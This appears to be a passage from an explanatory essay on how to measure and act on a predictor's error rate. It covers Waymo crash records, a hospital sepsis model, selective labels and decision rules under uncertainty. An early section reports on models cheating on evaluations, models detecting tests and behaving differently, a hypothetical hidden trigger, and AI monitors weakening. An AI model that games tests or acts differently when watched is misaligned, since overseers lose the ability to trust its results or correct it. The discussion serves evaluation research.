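The test was also small. One error in 50 problems gives an exact 95% confidence interval of about 0.05% to 10.6% for the error rate, which assumes the problems were a random sample from some population. But Chandra and colleagues got the problems from experts they had invited, many of whom they knew. They also ran each system only once.

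Marking can also be too generous. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new AI models, reports cheating in all its tests of what models can do. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains that a model may appear to complete a difficult task by exploiting a weakness in the test. An automatic marker that checks only the result will count this as a success.

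### When a model can recognise a test

The number of errors in a test is evidence about later use only if the test cases resemble the later ones in every way that affects the predictor's answers. Most image classifiers have no information about whether they are being tested, but language models read long instructions, files and messages, which can contain signs that a situation is artificial. If a model can tell tests from real use and behaves differently in the two, it can make no errors in tests and still have any error rate in use. A larger test of the same kind only gives a more precise estimate of the error rate in tests.

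AISI met this problem when it tested whether two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, would sabotage research on AI safety. Neither attempted to do so spontaneously. AISI did not conclude that they never would, partly because it could test only a limited number of situations and could not rule out that the models had detected the tests and behaved differently as a result.

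Making tests more realistic helps, but testers can't remove every difference between tests and real use. A model could in theory behave well until its input contains the factors of a huge number that nobody has yet factored. Testers can't include those factors in a test because they don't know them.

Random checks of answers from real use avoid this difficulty, since the checked answers are part of that use. Users have to choose at random which answers to check after the model has answered, or at least keep any sign of the choice out of what the model reads. When a model acts as an agent, for example by changing files or sending messages, checking afterwards may be too late. Developers therefore often have a second model monitor the first, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes. The second model reads the agent's actions and the reasoning text the agent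 writes while planning them, and can stop the agent before it does harm.

The monitor is another learned predictor with its own error rate. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening in new models, some faster than AISI had expected. An estimate of how often a monitor misses bad behaviour in older agents may therefore be too low for newer ones.

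## Records of predictors in use

Once a predictor is in use, people can count what happens in cases that arise on their own, rather than cases researchers chose for an experiment. The best public record of this kind is for driverless cars, which rely on learned predictors to recognise objects and anticipate what other road users will do. American operators must report crashes to the federal road-safety agency.

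A driverless car's crash rate differs from its error rate. Nobody marks each of the car's decisions as right or wrong, many wrong decisions do no harm, and another driver can hit a car that is doing everything right. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews reports on 78 driverless-car crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and finds serious mistakes by other drivers in many of them. Counting crashes can still show how often the cars are involved in someone getting hurt, which is what people mostly want to know.

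### How many miles without a death

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research institute RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to go to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. By the rule of three, 95% confidence that a fleet's rate is no higher than this requires a distance without any deaths of

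3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years.

The calculation assumes that no deaths occur. With one death, the same claim takes about 435 million miles, and with two, about 578 million. Estimating the rate takes many more miles than putting an upper limit on it. A count of x deaths varies by chance by about √x, so knowing the rate to within 20% requires (1.96/0.2)², or 96 deaths. At the human rate, that is 8.8 billion miles. If a fleet's fatality rate is really 20% below the human rate, an 80% chance of showing that it is safer requires 11 billion miles. For injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths, the same comparison takes 161 million.

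Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe by test-driving them before release. Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, similarly estimated that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, might need 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than an average driver, at its pace then of about 50,000 paid rides a week. Waymo later expanded well beyond that pace, and by the end of June 2026 it had driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel.

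### Waymo's record

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covers the first 56.7 million of these miles. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes than human drivers did in each of three categories, which were crashes with any reported injury, with an airbag deployment, and with a suspected serious injury or death. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where the rate of injury crashes was 96% lower (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common.

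Waymo has since published results for all 271 million miles. The first two columns of figures below follow from the reductions it reports. The last comes from applying the exact Poisson method, which Waymo also uses, to the number of crashes.

| Crashes over 271 million miles | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | 95% interval for Waymo's expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 157–212 |
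| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 63–100 |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 0.6–9 |

Even the upper ends of these intervals are far below the human figures, so chance cannot explain the differences. The choice of benchmark could explain part of them. Waymo takes police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the about 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without that correction, Waymo's injury rate would still be 74% lower than the human rate, instead of 82%. The other two rows of the table do not use this correction.

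Waymo supplies the mileage and does much of the analysis itself. Quartz, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, mentions calls for more independent studies. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, published one in July 2026, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. Its researchers reviewed 736 crashes of automated cars from several companies and judged that a person would probably have reported only 22% of them to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. Injury crashes were 81% less common, which is close to the company's own figure.

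Empty cars are another possible explanation for the drop in injury crashes. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger, so there is often no one inside to be injured. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes that set off airbags have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. That seems a good answer, although it doesn't show how much safer a passenger is.

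### Deaths are still too few to compare

At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles. A fleet with the same death rate would have none over that distance about 5% of the time. Waymo has driven almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but its record is not free of deaths. Andrew Miller's *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (2026) describes a crash in San Francisco in January 2025. A driver going 98 miles an hour hit a line of cars at a red light and killed someone in one of them. That car then bumped an empty Waymo.

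Even if that were the only death, the 95% upper limit on the rate would be 1.75 per 100 million miles, well above the human rate of 1.09. Excluding the crash because the Waymo was stationary would be unfair to human drivers, whose totals include people who were waiting at red lights. The human rate isn't the right benchmark, though, because it covers motorcycles, freeways and country roads. Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths because, it says, it hasn't driven enough miles to detect a difference.

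The 95% reduction in serious crashes suggests that deaths have probably fallen too, provided that the crashes Waymo's cars still have are not unusually deadly. That assumption is reasonable, because speeding and drunk driving cause many deaths and the cars do neither, but three crashes are too few to test it. In January 2026 Bloomberg published Zipper's *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. The headline is still correct about deaths, but it is now hard to defend for injuries on the streets where Waymo operates.

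Small counts can also make a predictor look more dangerous than it is. According to Gothamist, a report from Hunter College and the group Open Plans put Waymo's rate of crashes with serious injury or death at 1.5 times that of New York's for-hire cars. Miller writes that the San Francisco crash makes up a third of the statistical case, which means the case consists of three crashes. With so few crashes, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4, and that range doesn't account for uncertainty about whether crashes in Phoenix and San Francisco are a fair guide to New York.

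### Pooling versions and cities

Waymo keeps changing its software, and every change produces a new predictor, so the 271 million miles cover more than one. The company pools them because dividing them would leave too few miles per version for statistical tests, and it notes that researchers have long pooled different manufacturers' versions of automatic braking. Pooling is fine for estimating how Waymo's cars have affected safety so far. But it helps someone who gets into a car today judge the current version only if that version is about as safe as the earlier ones were on average.

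Suppose Waymo releases a new version to its whole fleet and drives 16 million miles with it, which now takes about four weeks. If the new version causes serious crashes ten times as often as the old average, it still has about a one in six chance of causing none in that time. Injury crashes are more informative, since the old rate would produce about 11 and a doubled rate about 22, which the company would probably notice. So an operator can check the common kinds of harm version by version, but for the rarest it has to rely on its development process. Waymo says it evaluates every release against acceptance criteria before using it.

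A low average crash rate can also hide a specific fault. Daniel Miller (2026) reports in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* that Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven past ramp closures into construction sites. Few of the pooled miles involve a closed ramp, so the average is almost no guide to what the cars do there.

Waymo's crash rate in the IIHS study also varied by city. It was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little, so the pooled 68% describes none of the three well. Waymo (2026) calculated that a typical driver would have had 1.2 crashes with serious injury or death over Waymo's first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, and its cars had none. That is a 100% reduction, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had no such crashes 30% of the time.

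Waymo's reductions in injury crashes in its first five cities range from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. If a sixth city were exchangeable with these five, the chance that its reduction would be smaller than all of theirs would be at most one in six, ignoring the noise in each city's figure. But Waymo chose where to start, and none of the five cities gets much snow, so its record is very little evidence of how it would perform in Minneapolis in January.

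### A sepsis model at a new hospital

Medical predictors have no equivalent of the crash-reporting rule, so someone has to choose to check how well they work. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, built a model that repeatedly scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Epic reported its AUC as between 0.76 and 0.83.

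In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published an independent check of the sepsis model at the University of Michigan's hospital. They used the records of 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019 to determine which patients had developed sepsis, without using the model's scores. The model's AUC was 0.63.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

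Epic's sepsis model missed two thirds of the septic patients and raised about seven false alarms for every correct one. Epic released a revised model in 2022, so these figures describe the earlier version. They are still a good example of how far a developer's performance figures can be from those measured at a particular hospital.

In 2024, Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, found that the model did about as well as random guessing when they used only its scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood. Much of its apparent skill came from patients whose doctors already suspected an infection.

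Some predictors do better than this at new sites. In 2025 Timothy Poterucha and colleagues described EchoNext, a network that looks for structural heart disease in an electrocardiogram, a cheap recording of the heart's electrical activity. Its AUC fell modestly, from about 0.85 in the hospital system where they had developed it to around 0.8 at three outside medical centres. The correct answers came from echocardiograms, ultrasound scans of the heart, so the figures describe only patients whose doctors had a reason to order one.

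### Selective labels

That restriction is an example of what researchers call the selective labels problem. The people using a predictor often learn the right answer only for some cases, and the prediction partly determines which ones.

Suppose a bank's program approves 8,000 of 10,000 loan applicants, and 400 of those borrowers fail to repay. The bank can calculate from its files that 5% of the approvals were errors. Rejecting an applicant who would have repaid is also an error, but the bank never finds out how many of the 2,000 rejected applicants would have repaid.

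| Rejected applicants who would have repaid | Errors among all 10,000 | True error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 4% |
| 200 | 600 | 6% |
| 1,600 | 2,000 | 20% |
| 2,000 | 2,400 | 24% |

The bank's files look the same in every row, and another ten years of lending the same way would not help it choose between the rows. The files can even make a worse program look better. A stricter program that approves only the 5,000 safest applicants might show an error rate of 2% while turning away thousands of people who would have repaid.

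The bank can fix this by lending to 100 randomly chosen applicants whom the program rejects. If 80 of them repay, Hoeffding's inequality puts the share of wrong rejections between 66% and 94%, with 95% confidence, and the true error rate between about 17% and 23%. The bank takes on 20 bad loans to learn this. Random checks are harder to justify in a hospital if they mean biopsies on people who seem healthy.

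Poterucha and colleagues ran EchoNext on nearly 85,000 patients who had never had an echocardiogram, and it rated more than 7,500 of them as high-risk. Over the next year, 55% of these high-risk patients had an echocardiogram as part of their ordinary care, and nearly three quarters of those tested had structural heart disease. The share of all high-risk patients with the disease was therefore between about 41%, if none of the untested patients had it, and about 86%, if all of them did. The true figure is probably nearer the lower end, because doctors tend to order the test for patients with symptoms.

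### Predictions that change the outcome

The doctors in that study did not see EchoNext's ratings, so the ratings could not affect the patients' care. Normally people act on a predictor's output, and their actions can change whether the prediction comes true. In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this performative prediction.

A correct prediction can look like a mistake when people act on it. Suppose a sepsis program correctly warns about 100 patients, doctors give them antibiotics, and the antibiotics prevent sepsis in 60 of them. The hospital's records will show 40 correct alerts and 60 false alarms. They would show the same if a worse program had flagged 60 patients who were never in danger.

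The opposite case is worse, because acting on the predictions hides the errors. Suppose a program classifies 100 patients in intensive care as certain to die, though 40 of them would live with full treatment. The doctors believe the program and stop treating them, so all 100 die and the program's record is perfect. Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model can cause this kind of harm and still discriminate well between patients after a hospital starts using it, so good results in use don't prove that the model is helping.

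More data of the same kind will not reveal either effect. A hospital can run the program silently, as Poterucha and colleagues did, and count its errors before anyone acts on its predictions. But this measures accuracy under existing care, so the figure goes out of date if the program later changes that care. A randomised trial, in which doctors see the predictions for some patients and not for others, avoids this problem by comparing patients' outcomes. It shows whether using the program is better than not using it, which may be what the hospital most wants to know, but it doesn't give an error rate.

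### When a record becomes a frequency

Waymo's injury crashes now resemble the insurer's claims from the first section. They are common enough to count, they come to light whatever the software predicted, and the company publishes the miles needed to calculate a rate. The IIHS counted 50 Cruise crashes and 10 Zoox crashes of the kind people report to the police, but neither robotaxi company had published its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot tell which is safer. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does not need mileage because it compares only the mix of crash types. It can show which types make up an unusually large share of driverless cars' crashes, but not how often those cars crash.

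Collecting more of the same records would never be enough for the bank, because the way it collects them always leaves out the missing outcomes. The outcomes needed to check the sepsis model did exist, but someone had to match them with the model's scores.

Until enough outcomes have been counted to establish a predictor's error rate, the people it affects bear an unknown risk. Over the 275 million miles of Kalra and Paddock's test, a fleet as deadly as human drivers would kill about three people, and one twice as deadly would kill about six. Pedestrians in San Francisco and Phoenix did not choose to be part of that test. They were probably safer for it, with about 840 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, but nobody could have shown this from the road record when the first cars went out without a driver.

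At Michigan, the sepsis model missed 1,709 septic patients, though doctors recognised many of them without its help. Only 7% of all septic patients were flagged by the model and had not received antibiotics in time. Staff also had to deal with alerts on 18% of all hospital stays. Hundreds of other hospitals were using the same model, and the Michigan count does not show how many patients it missed at those hospitals.

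## What decision rules recommend when the error rate is unknown

A hospital that does not know its program's error rate still has to decide who reads its scans. The statistician Abraham Wald developed a general theory of such decisions in the 1940s and presented it in *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950).

### Wald's framework

The decision maker lists the available actions and the state space, which is the set of situations they consider possible. A loss function specifies how bad each action would be in each situation. If data will arrive before the decision, the decision maker chooses a rule that assigns an action to every possible set of data. Wald judged such a rule by its average loss in each situation, taken over all the data that could arise in that situation.

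Suppose a hospital's own readers are wrong on 10% of scans, and the predictor's error rate e is somewhere between 2% and 30%. The hospital can pick any share p of its scans at random for the predictor and give the rest to its readers. If all errors do equal harm, the expected number of errors per 100 scans is

L(p, e) = 10(1 − p) + ep = 10 + p(e − 10),

with e in percent.

Missing labels can produce a range like this, as in the bank's loan files. Suppose the hospital has run the predictor silently on a very large number of scans and found errors on 2% of them. It has learned the diagnosis for only 72% of the patients, because the other 28% never came back. The predictor's error rate is then somewhere between 2%, if it was right about every missing patient, and 30%, if it was wrong about all of them. Economists call this partial identification. Manski (2026) points out in *Coping with Inductive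 Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that the width of such a range equals the missing share.

### One example under four rules

The hospital should send every scan to the predictor if e is below 10% and none if e is above 10%, but it doesn't know which is true. Decision theorists agree that nobody should choose an action when another does at least as well in every situation and better in some. This rule excludes nothing here, because whatever share of the scans the hospital sends, any other share would do worse for some values of e.

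One way to choose is to put a prior on e and minimise the expected loss:

minimise over p: E[L(p, e)] = 10 + p(E[e] − 10).

Because the loss is linear in p, only the mean of the prior matters, and the hospital does best by sending the predictor either all of the scans or none. The threshold is a mean of 10%. A uniform prior from 2% to 30% has a mean of 16%, so each scan sent to the predictor adds 0.06 expected errors, and the hospital sends none. If the mean were below 10%, it would send all of them. Manski shows that a planner with a prior may split the cases if the loss is curved, for example if 100 errors in a month do more than twice the harm of 50.

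Wald also studied the minimax rule, which needs no prior:

minimise over p: the maximum over e of L(p, e).

The worst case is e = 30%, where the loss is 10 + 20p. This is smallest at p = 0, so the hospital sends no scans to the predictor.

In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage suggested minimising the largest regret instead. Regret in meta-induction compared a forecast with the best candidate. Here it compares an action with the best action for the true value of e:

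minimise over p: the maximum over e of [ L(p, e) − the lowest loss possible at e ].

If e is 30%, the readers are the better choice and the regret is 20p. If e is 2%, the predictor is the better choice and the regret is 8(1 − p). Sending more scans to the predictor raises the first regret and lowers the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at p = 8/28, or about 29%. The largest regret is then 5.7 errors per 100 scans. Values of e between 2% and 30% give smaller regrets.

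The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a weighted average of the best and worst cases, with a weight w on the best:

minimise over p: w(10 − 8p) + (1 − w)(10 + 20p) = 10 + p(20 − 28w).

Under Hurwicz's rule, the predictor gets every scan if w is above 20/28, or about 0.71, and none if w is below that. The rule doesn't set w, so a hospital using it has to decide how optimistic to be.

| Share sent to the predictor | Errors per 100 if e = 2% | Errors per 100 if e = 30% | Largest regret |
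|---|---|---|---|
| None (minimax, uniform prior, Hurwicz with w below 0.71) | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 29% (minimax regret) | 7.7 | 15.7 | 5.7 |
| All (prior mean below 10%, Hurwicz with w above 0.71) | 2 | 30 | 20 |

The split is a hedge. Whatever e turns out to be, the hospital will have sent some scans to the wrong reader, but not all of them.

### When errors differ in cost

The predictor's errors may do more harm than the readers' errors, perhaps because it tends to miss tumours while the readers tend to raise false alarms. If each of its errors does twice as much harm on average, its harm per 100 scans equals that of 4 to 60 reader errors, compared with 10 for the readers, and the same calculations give different results.

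| | Predictor's errors half as harmful | Equally harmful | Twice as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share under minimax | None | None | None |
| Share under minimax regret | 64% | 29% | 11% |
| The prior favours the predictor if its mean is below | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Hurwicz's rule favours the predictor if w is above | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

Under the uniform prior, whose mean is 16%, the predictor is now the better choice in the column where its errors are half as harmful. All four rules assign it no cases if its errors do more than five times as much harm as the readers' errors, because it is then worse even at an error rate of 2%. They assign it every case if its errors do less than a third as much harm, because it is then better even at 30%.

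### What a little data changes

Suppose the hospital can trace 20 of the missing patients, chosen at random, and find out their diagnoses before it decides. If the predictor is wrong about a share m of the missing patients, its overall error rate is (2 + 28m)%. This is below 10% when m is below 2/7, or about 29%. So a sensible rule is to use the predictor for every scan if it was wrong about at most five of the 20, and for none otherwise.

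The expected regret of this rule is the chance that it leads to the worse choice, multiplied by the difference in error rate between the two choices. For example, if m is 22%, the predictor's error rate is about 8.2%, which is 1.8 points lower than the readers'. The chance that it was wrong about six or more of the 20 is 27%, so the expected regret is about 0.5 points. No other value of m gives a noticeably larger expected regret. Twenty diagnoses therefore reduce the largest regret from 5.7 points to about 0.5.

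The same 20 diagnoses don't help a hospital that follows minimax. Any rule that could lead it to use the predictor has some chance of doing so when e is above 10%, which raises the expected loss above 10. The hospital can keep its worst expected loss at 10 only by never using the predictor, even after tracing 1,000 patients without finding an error.

*Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2026) proves a similar result for a large class of problems in which even unlimited data may not reveal which of two policies is better. A policy-maker who follows the minimax rule keeps the existing policy whatever the data show. Savage called the rule "ultrapessimistic" for reasons like this. It makes more sense against an opponent who chooses the worst case, such as a spammer who adapts to a filter, than for missing patients, who are not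 trying to make a predictor fail.

### Judging a method over every sample and population

Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*, want machine-learning researchers to evaluate their methods using Wald's statistical decision theory. They object that a test error, or a score in a competition with a hidden test set, reflects only one training sample, and a different sample would have produced a different predictor.

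One proposal is to average a method's loss over all the training samples it might have received, repeat this for every population that could have produced the data and every population in which people might use the predictor, and prefer a method whose largest regret is small.

The calculation for 20 traced patients was a small version of what a researcher would do for a real learning method. The researcher would choose a grid of possible situations and have a computer draw many samples in each. For each situation, the computer applies the method to every sample, records how often the resulting decision is wrong, and multiplies that frequency by the loss from a wrong decision in that situation. The largest product on the grid is the method's maximum regret.

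This takes a lot of computing because the grid has to cover every situation the researcher thinks possible. Finding the best method also means searching through methods, and nobody has a general technique for that. Dominitz and Manski admit that their approach is not yet feasible for a model like Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer's, which predicts blocked heart arteries from more than 16,000 facts about each patient, using data from almost 250,000 emergency visits.

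Some economists avoid much of the computation by using approximations that become exact as the sample grows without limit. Dominitz and Manski reply that there is little evidence on how well these approximations work at the sample sizes people actually have. A proof of consistency is unhelpful to a hospital for the same reason.

A reviewer of Dominitz and Manski's paper objected that machine learning had produced breakthroughs nobody could have imagined 15 years earlier, despite lacking this kind of rigour. Dominitz and Manski credit those breakthroughs to more data, faster computers and new methods, and see no direct contribution from test sets. That seems too dismissive, because researchers needed some way to find out which new methods were better.

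Their criticism also matters more to developers than to hospitals. A hospital buys one finished program, so it has no reason to care what other training samples would have produced. If it had labelled scans of its own, it could estimate the program's error rate directly by counting errors. Without labels, it has to consider which populations are possible. The hospital must specify those populations to use Wald's theory, which doesn't provide them.

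### Certified decisions

A hospital can be cautious and still learn from data if it lets the data narrow the range first. Andrews and Chen (2025), in *Certified Decisions*, develop this idea. A certified decision is a recommended action together with a limit R on its loss, from a procedure that satisfies

Pr[ loss of the recommended action ≤ R ] ≥ 1 − α

in every situation the analyst regards as possible. One way to produce such a pair is to calculate a confidence interval, choose the action with the smallest worst-case loss inside it, and report that loss as R.

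Suppose the predictor was right about all 20 traced patients. Then, with 95% confidence, it is wrong about at most 14% of the missing patients, and its overall error rate is at most 5.9%. The hospital sends it every scan, with a certificate of at most 5.9 errors per 100. If the predictor was instead wrong about three of the 20, the upper limit on its overall error rate is 11.6%, and the hospital keeps its readers, even though the best estimate of that rate is only 6.2%.

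Andrews and Chen prove that this recipe can match or improve on any other procedure that issues valid certificates. Suppose another procedure recommends an action and certifies that its loss is at most R. The situations in which the action's loss would be at most R form a confidence set, because they include the true situation with probability at least 1 − α. Choosing the action with the smallest worst-case loss over that set gives a limit no higher than R.

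A manager who knows no statistics can also use these certificates. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1 and a safe action has a loss of C. A manager who follows the recommendation only when R is at most C has an expected loss of at most C + α(1 − C). With C = 0.10 and α = 0.05, the limit is 14.5%. The extra 4.5 points cover the case where the certificate fails and the predictor is always wrong. In the example, the error rate can't exceed 30%, so the limit falls to 11%.

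Dominitz and Manski write that confidence intervals have no obvious interpretation in Wald's theory, but Andrews and Chen have now given them one. The analyst can also use regret as the loss. After three errors among the 20 patients, the 95% interval for the overall error rate is 2.9% to 12.6%. If the true rate lies in that interval, the predictor is at most 2.6 points worse than the best choice and the readers are at most 7.1 points worse, so a hospital that had to choose between them would pick the predictor.

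Andrews and Chen also apply their method to choosing a language model, using ratings from Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. When they compared non-proprietary models on both price and quality, GLM 5.3 had a slightly higher estimate than Mimo 2.5, but Mimo's estimate was more precise. The procedures that could take precision into account chose Mimo and gave a tighter guarantee than those that had to certify the model with the higher estimate.

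### Acting on a set of labels

Conformal prediction produces a set of labels for each scan, and using it requires a decision rule for individual patients. Suppose a doctor has three options with these losses.

| | Patient is healthy | Patient is ill |
|---|---|---|
| Send home | 0 | 100 |
| Order more tests | 5 | 10 |
| Treat now | 30 | 0 |

A cautious doctor considers only the labels in the set and takes the action with the smallest worst-case loss. If the set contains only "healthy", the patient goes home, and if it contains only "diseased", treatment starts. If it contains both, the doctor orders more tests, where the loss is at most 10.

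In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) prove that this is the best policy for someone who knows only how often the sets contain the right label, say 90% of the time, and wants a limit on the loss that holds equally often. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) adds that any sets that contain the right label this often give a valid limit, but well-designed sets give a better one. Kiyani and colleagues design the sets with the user's losses in mind.

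The guarantee does not limit the loss in the other 10% of cases. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that a set gives no quantitative assessment of risk. Suppose the program gives a scan a 92% probability of being healthy and an 8% probability of being diseased. With the 20% cut-off used earlier, the set contains only "healthy" and the patient goes home. But if those probabilities are right, the expected loss is 8 from sending the patient home and only 5.4 from doing more tests.

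For a doctor who wants a low average loss, Kiyani and colleagues instead recommend calibrated probabilities. When forecasts are calibrated, disease appears in 8% of the scans given an 8% chance of disease. The doctor then does best by acting as if the forecasts were correct. Calibration, like coverage, can fail when the data distribution shifts.

### An extra option can change the choice

Under minimax regret, adding a new option can change which of the existing options ranks higher, which many people find irrational. Suppose program A is wrong on 2% of scans if the hospital's scanners resemble those in its training data, and on 15% if they don't. The readers are wrong on 10% either way. A vendor then offers program B, which suits different scanners.

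| | Error rate if scanners are similar | Error rate if they are different | Largest regret without B | Largest regret with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 10% | 10% | 8 | 8 |
| Program A | 2% | 15% | 5 | 12 |
| Program B | 40% | 3% | | 38 |

A hospital that must pick one option chooses A when B is unavailable. Adding B makes it switch to its readers, even though it never chooses B. If the hospital can split its scans among the options, adding B cuts A's share from about 62% to about 8%, and B still gets no scans.

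A defender of the rule can answer that regret measures how far the hospital falls short of what it could have achieved. Once B exists, the hospital could achieve an error rate of 3% with the different scanners, so relying on A with those scanners is a bigger mistake than before. This explains why the choice changes, but a vendor could still keep A out of a hospital by advertising a program nobody would buy. Minimax, Hurwicz's rule and expected loss avoid this problem because they score each option without reference to the others.

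Minimax regret can also leave the choice open. In the problems Montiel Olea and colleagues study, if the range of possible effects is wide enough, infinitely many rules have the same smallest maximum regret. All of these rules mix the two policies for at least some data, and they can recommend quite different shares for the same data. Montiel Olea and colleagues suggest using the rule that mixes least often. Their main example is a policy-maker judging a policy from its measured effects in other countries, assuming a limit on how much the effect can vary between similar countries. A hospital relying on error rates from other hospitals is in much the same position.

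### Where the prior and the range come from

A uniform prior is not a neutral way to express ignorance about e, because its recommendation depends on how the error rate is described. A vendor might describe the same predictor by the number of scans it reads per error, which is between 3.3 and 50. A uniform prior on that number gives a mean error rate of 5.8%, so the hospital should now send the predictor every scan, even though neither the predictor nor the hospital's knowledge of it has changed.

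People who use priors can reply that a hospital is never this ignorant. *Expected Value of Sample Information Calculations for Risk Prediction Model Validation* (Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues, 2025) mentions several sources for a prior, such as results from other populations, discounted for the differences, or a formal survey of experts. These are reasonable sources, but someone has to decide how large the discount should be. Decision makers who can defend only part of a prior can also state lower and upper probabilities and guard against the worst prior within those bounds, much as in conservative Bayesian inference.

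The rules that avoid priors depend instead on the range of error rates the hospital considers possible. If the hospital thinks the predictor's error rate could be as high as 50%, minimax regret recommends sending the predictor 17% of the scans instead of 29%. If the hospital allows for any rate from 0% to 100%, the share is 10%, and Hurwicz's rule then requires a weight above 0.9 on the best case.

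The hospital could rely on its range because no pattern of diagnoses among the missing 28% of patients could put the error rate outside it. The range would still be wrong for next year's scans if the hospital bought a new scanner. Manski describes the state space as a list of "known unknowns" and accepts that decision theory has no answer to possibilities that nobody has thought of. This is close to Leibniz's point about new diseases. The decision rules recommend a choice under what Knight calls uncertainty, but they don't supply the probabilities that would make it what he calls risk.

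### Costlier errors demand more evidence

Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that this risk makes value judgements part of science. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Sterkenburg's *Values in Machine Learning* discusses an example from Gabbrielle Johnson, who applies the argument to algorithms. A program that detects people in images doesn't need to be as accurate when it switches on an office light as when it keeps a driverless car from hitting someone.

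The more harmful a predictor's errors are, the more evidence the hospital needs before using it. Suppose the predictor in the scan example has an error rate of either 2% or 30%, and the hospital has to use it for all scans or none. With equally harmful errors, the hospital gains 8 per 100 scans if the rate is 2% and loses 20 if it is 30%. Using the predictor then has the lower expected loss if the probability of the 2% rate is above 20/28, or 71%. If the predictor's errors do twice as much harm, the gain is 6 and the loss is 50, which raises the threshold to 89%. If they do four times as much harm, the threshold is 98%.

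The good predictor is right on 98% of scans and the bad one on 70%, so each correct answer multiplies the odds that the hospital has the good predictor by 1.4. Starting from even odds, the hospital needs three correct answers in a row to reach the threshold when errors do equal harm, seven when the predictor's errors do twice as much harm, and twelve when they do four times as much.

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists can report probabilities and leave the acceptance of hypotheses to others. Rudner had already answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 71% accepts the hypothesis that the probability is 71%. Manski denies that anyone has to accept or reject a hypothesis. A hospital that sends 29% of its scans to the predictor has not accepted that the predictor is good or that it is bad. Manski proposes expected regret as the measure of inductive risk because it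 multiplies the chance of a wrong decision by the harm that decision would do. Medical researchers usually design trials with a 5% chance of approving a useless treatment and a 10 to 20% chance of missing a good one, regardless of how much harm each error would do.

Manski wants society to choose the loss function and researchers to supply the state space, which here is the set of possible error rates. These tasks are hard to separate, because a researcher who wants to exclude an error rate of 30% as far-fetched should first judge how much harm would result if it were true. Sterkenburg thinks some arguments that values influence learning algorithms are hasty, because epistemic reasons also guide the algorithms' design, but he agrees that such judgements are unavoidable in practice.

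### Paying for labels

The hospital can also delay its choice and pay for more diagnoses. With the uniform prior, it uses its readers and expects 10 errors per 100 scans. If it could learn e exactly, it would switch to the predictor whenever e was below 10%. The probability of a switch is 8/28, and switching would prevent an average of 4 errors per 100 scans. Learning e exactly would therefore reduce expected errors by 8/28 × 4, or about 1.14 per 100 scans.

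Tracing n of the missing patients is worth somewhat less. The uniform prior on e is also a uniform prior on m, the share of missing patients the predictor is wrong about. After k errors among n traced patients, the expected value of m is (k + 1)/(n + 2), and the hospital switches to the predictor if this is below 2/7. Every k from 0 to n is equally probable in advance, so the expected saving per 100 scans is

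28 × the sum of [ 2/7 − (k + 1)/(n + 2) ] / (n + 1),

taken over the values of k for which the square bracket is positive.

| Missing patients traced | Expected saving in errors per 100 scans |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 1.01 |
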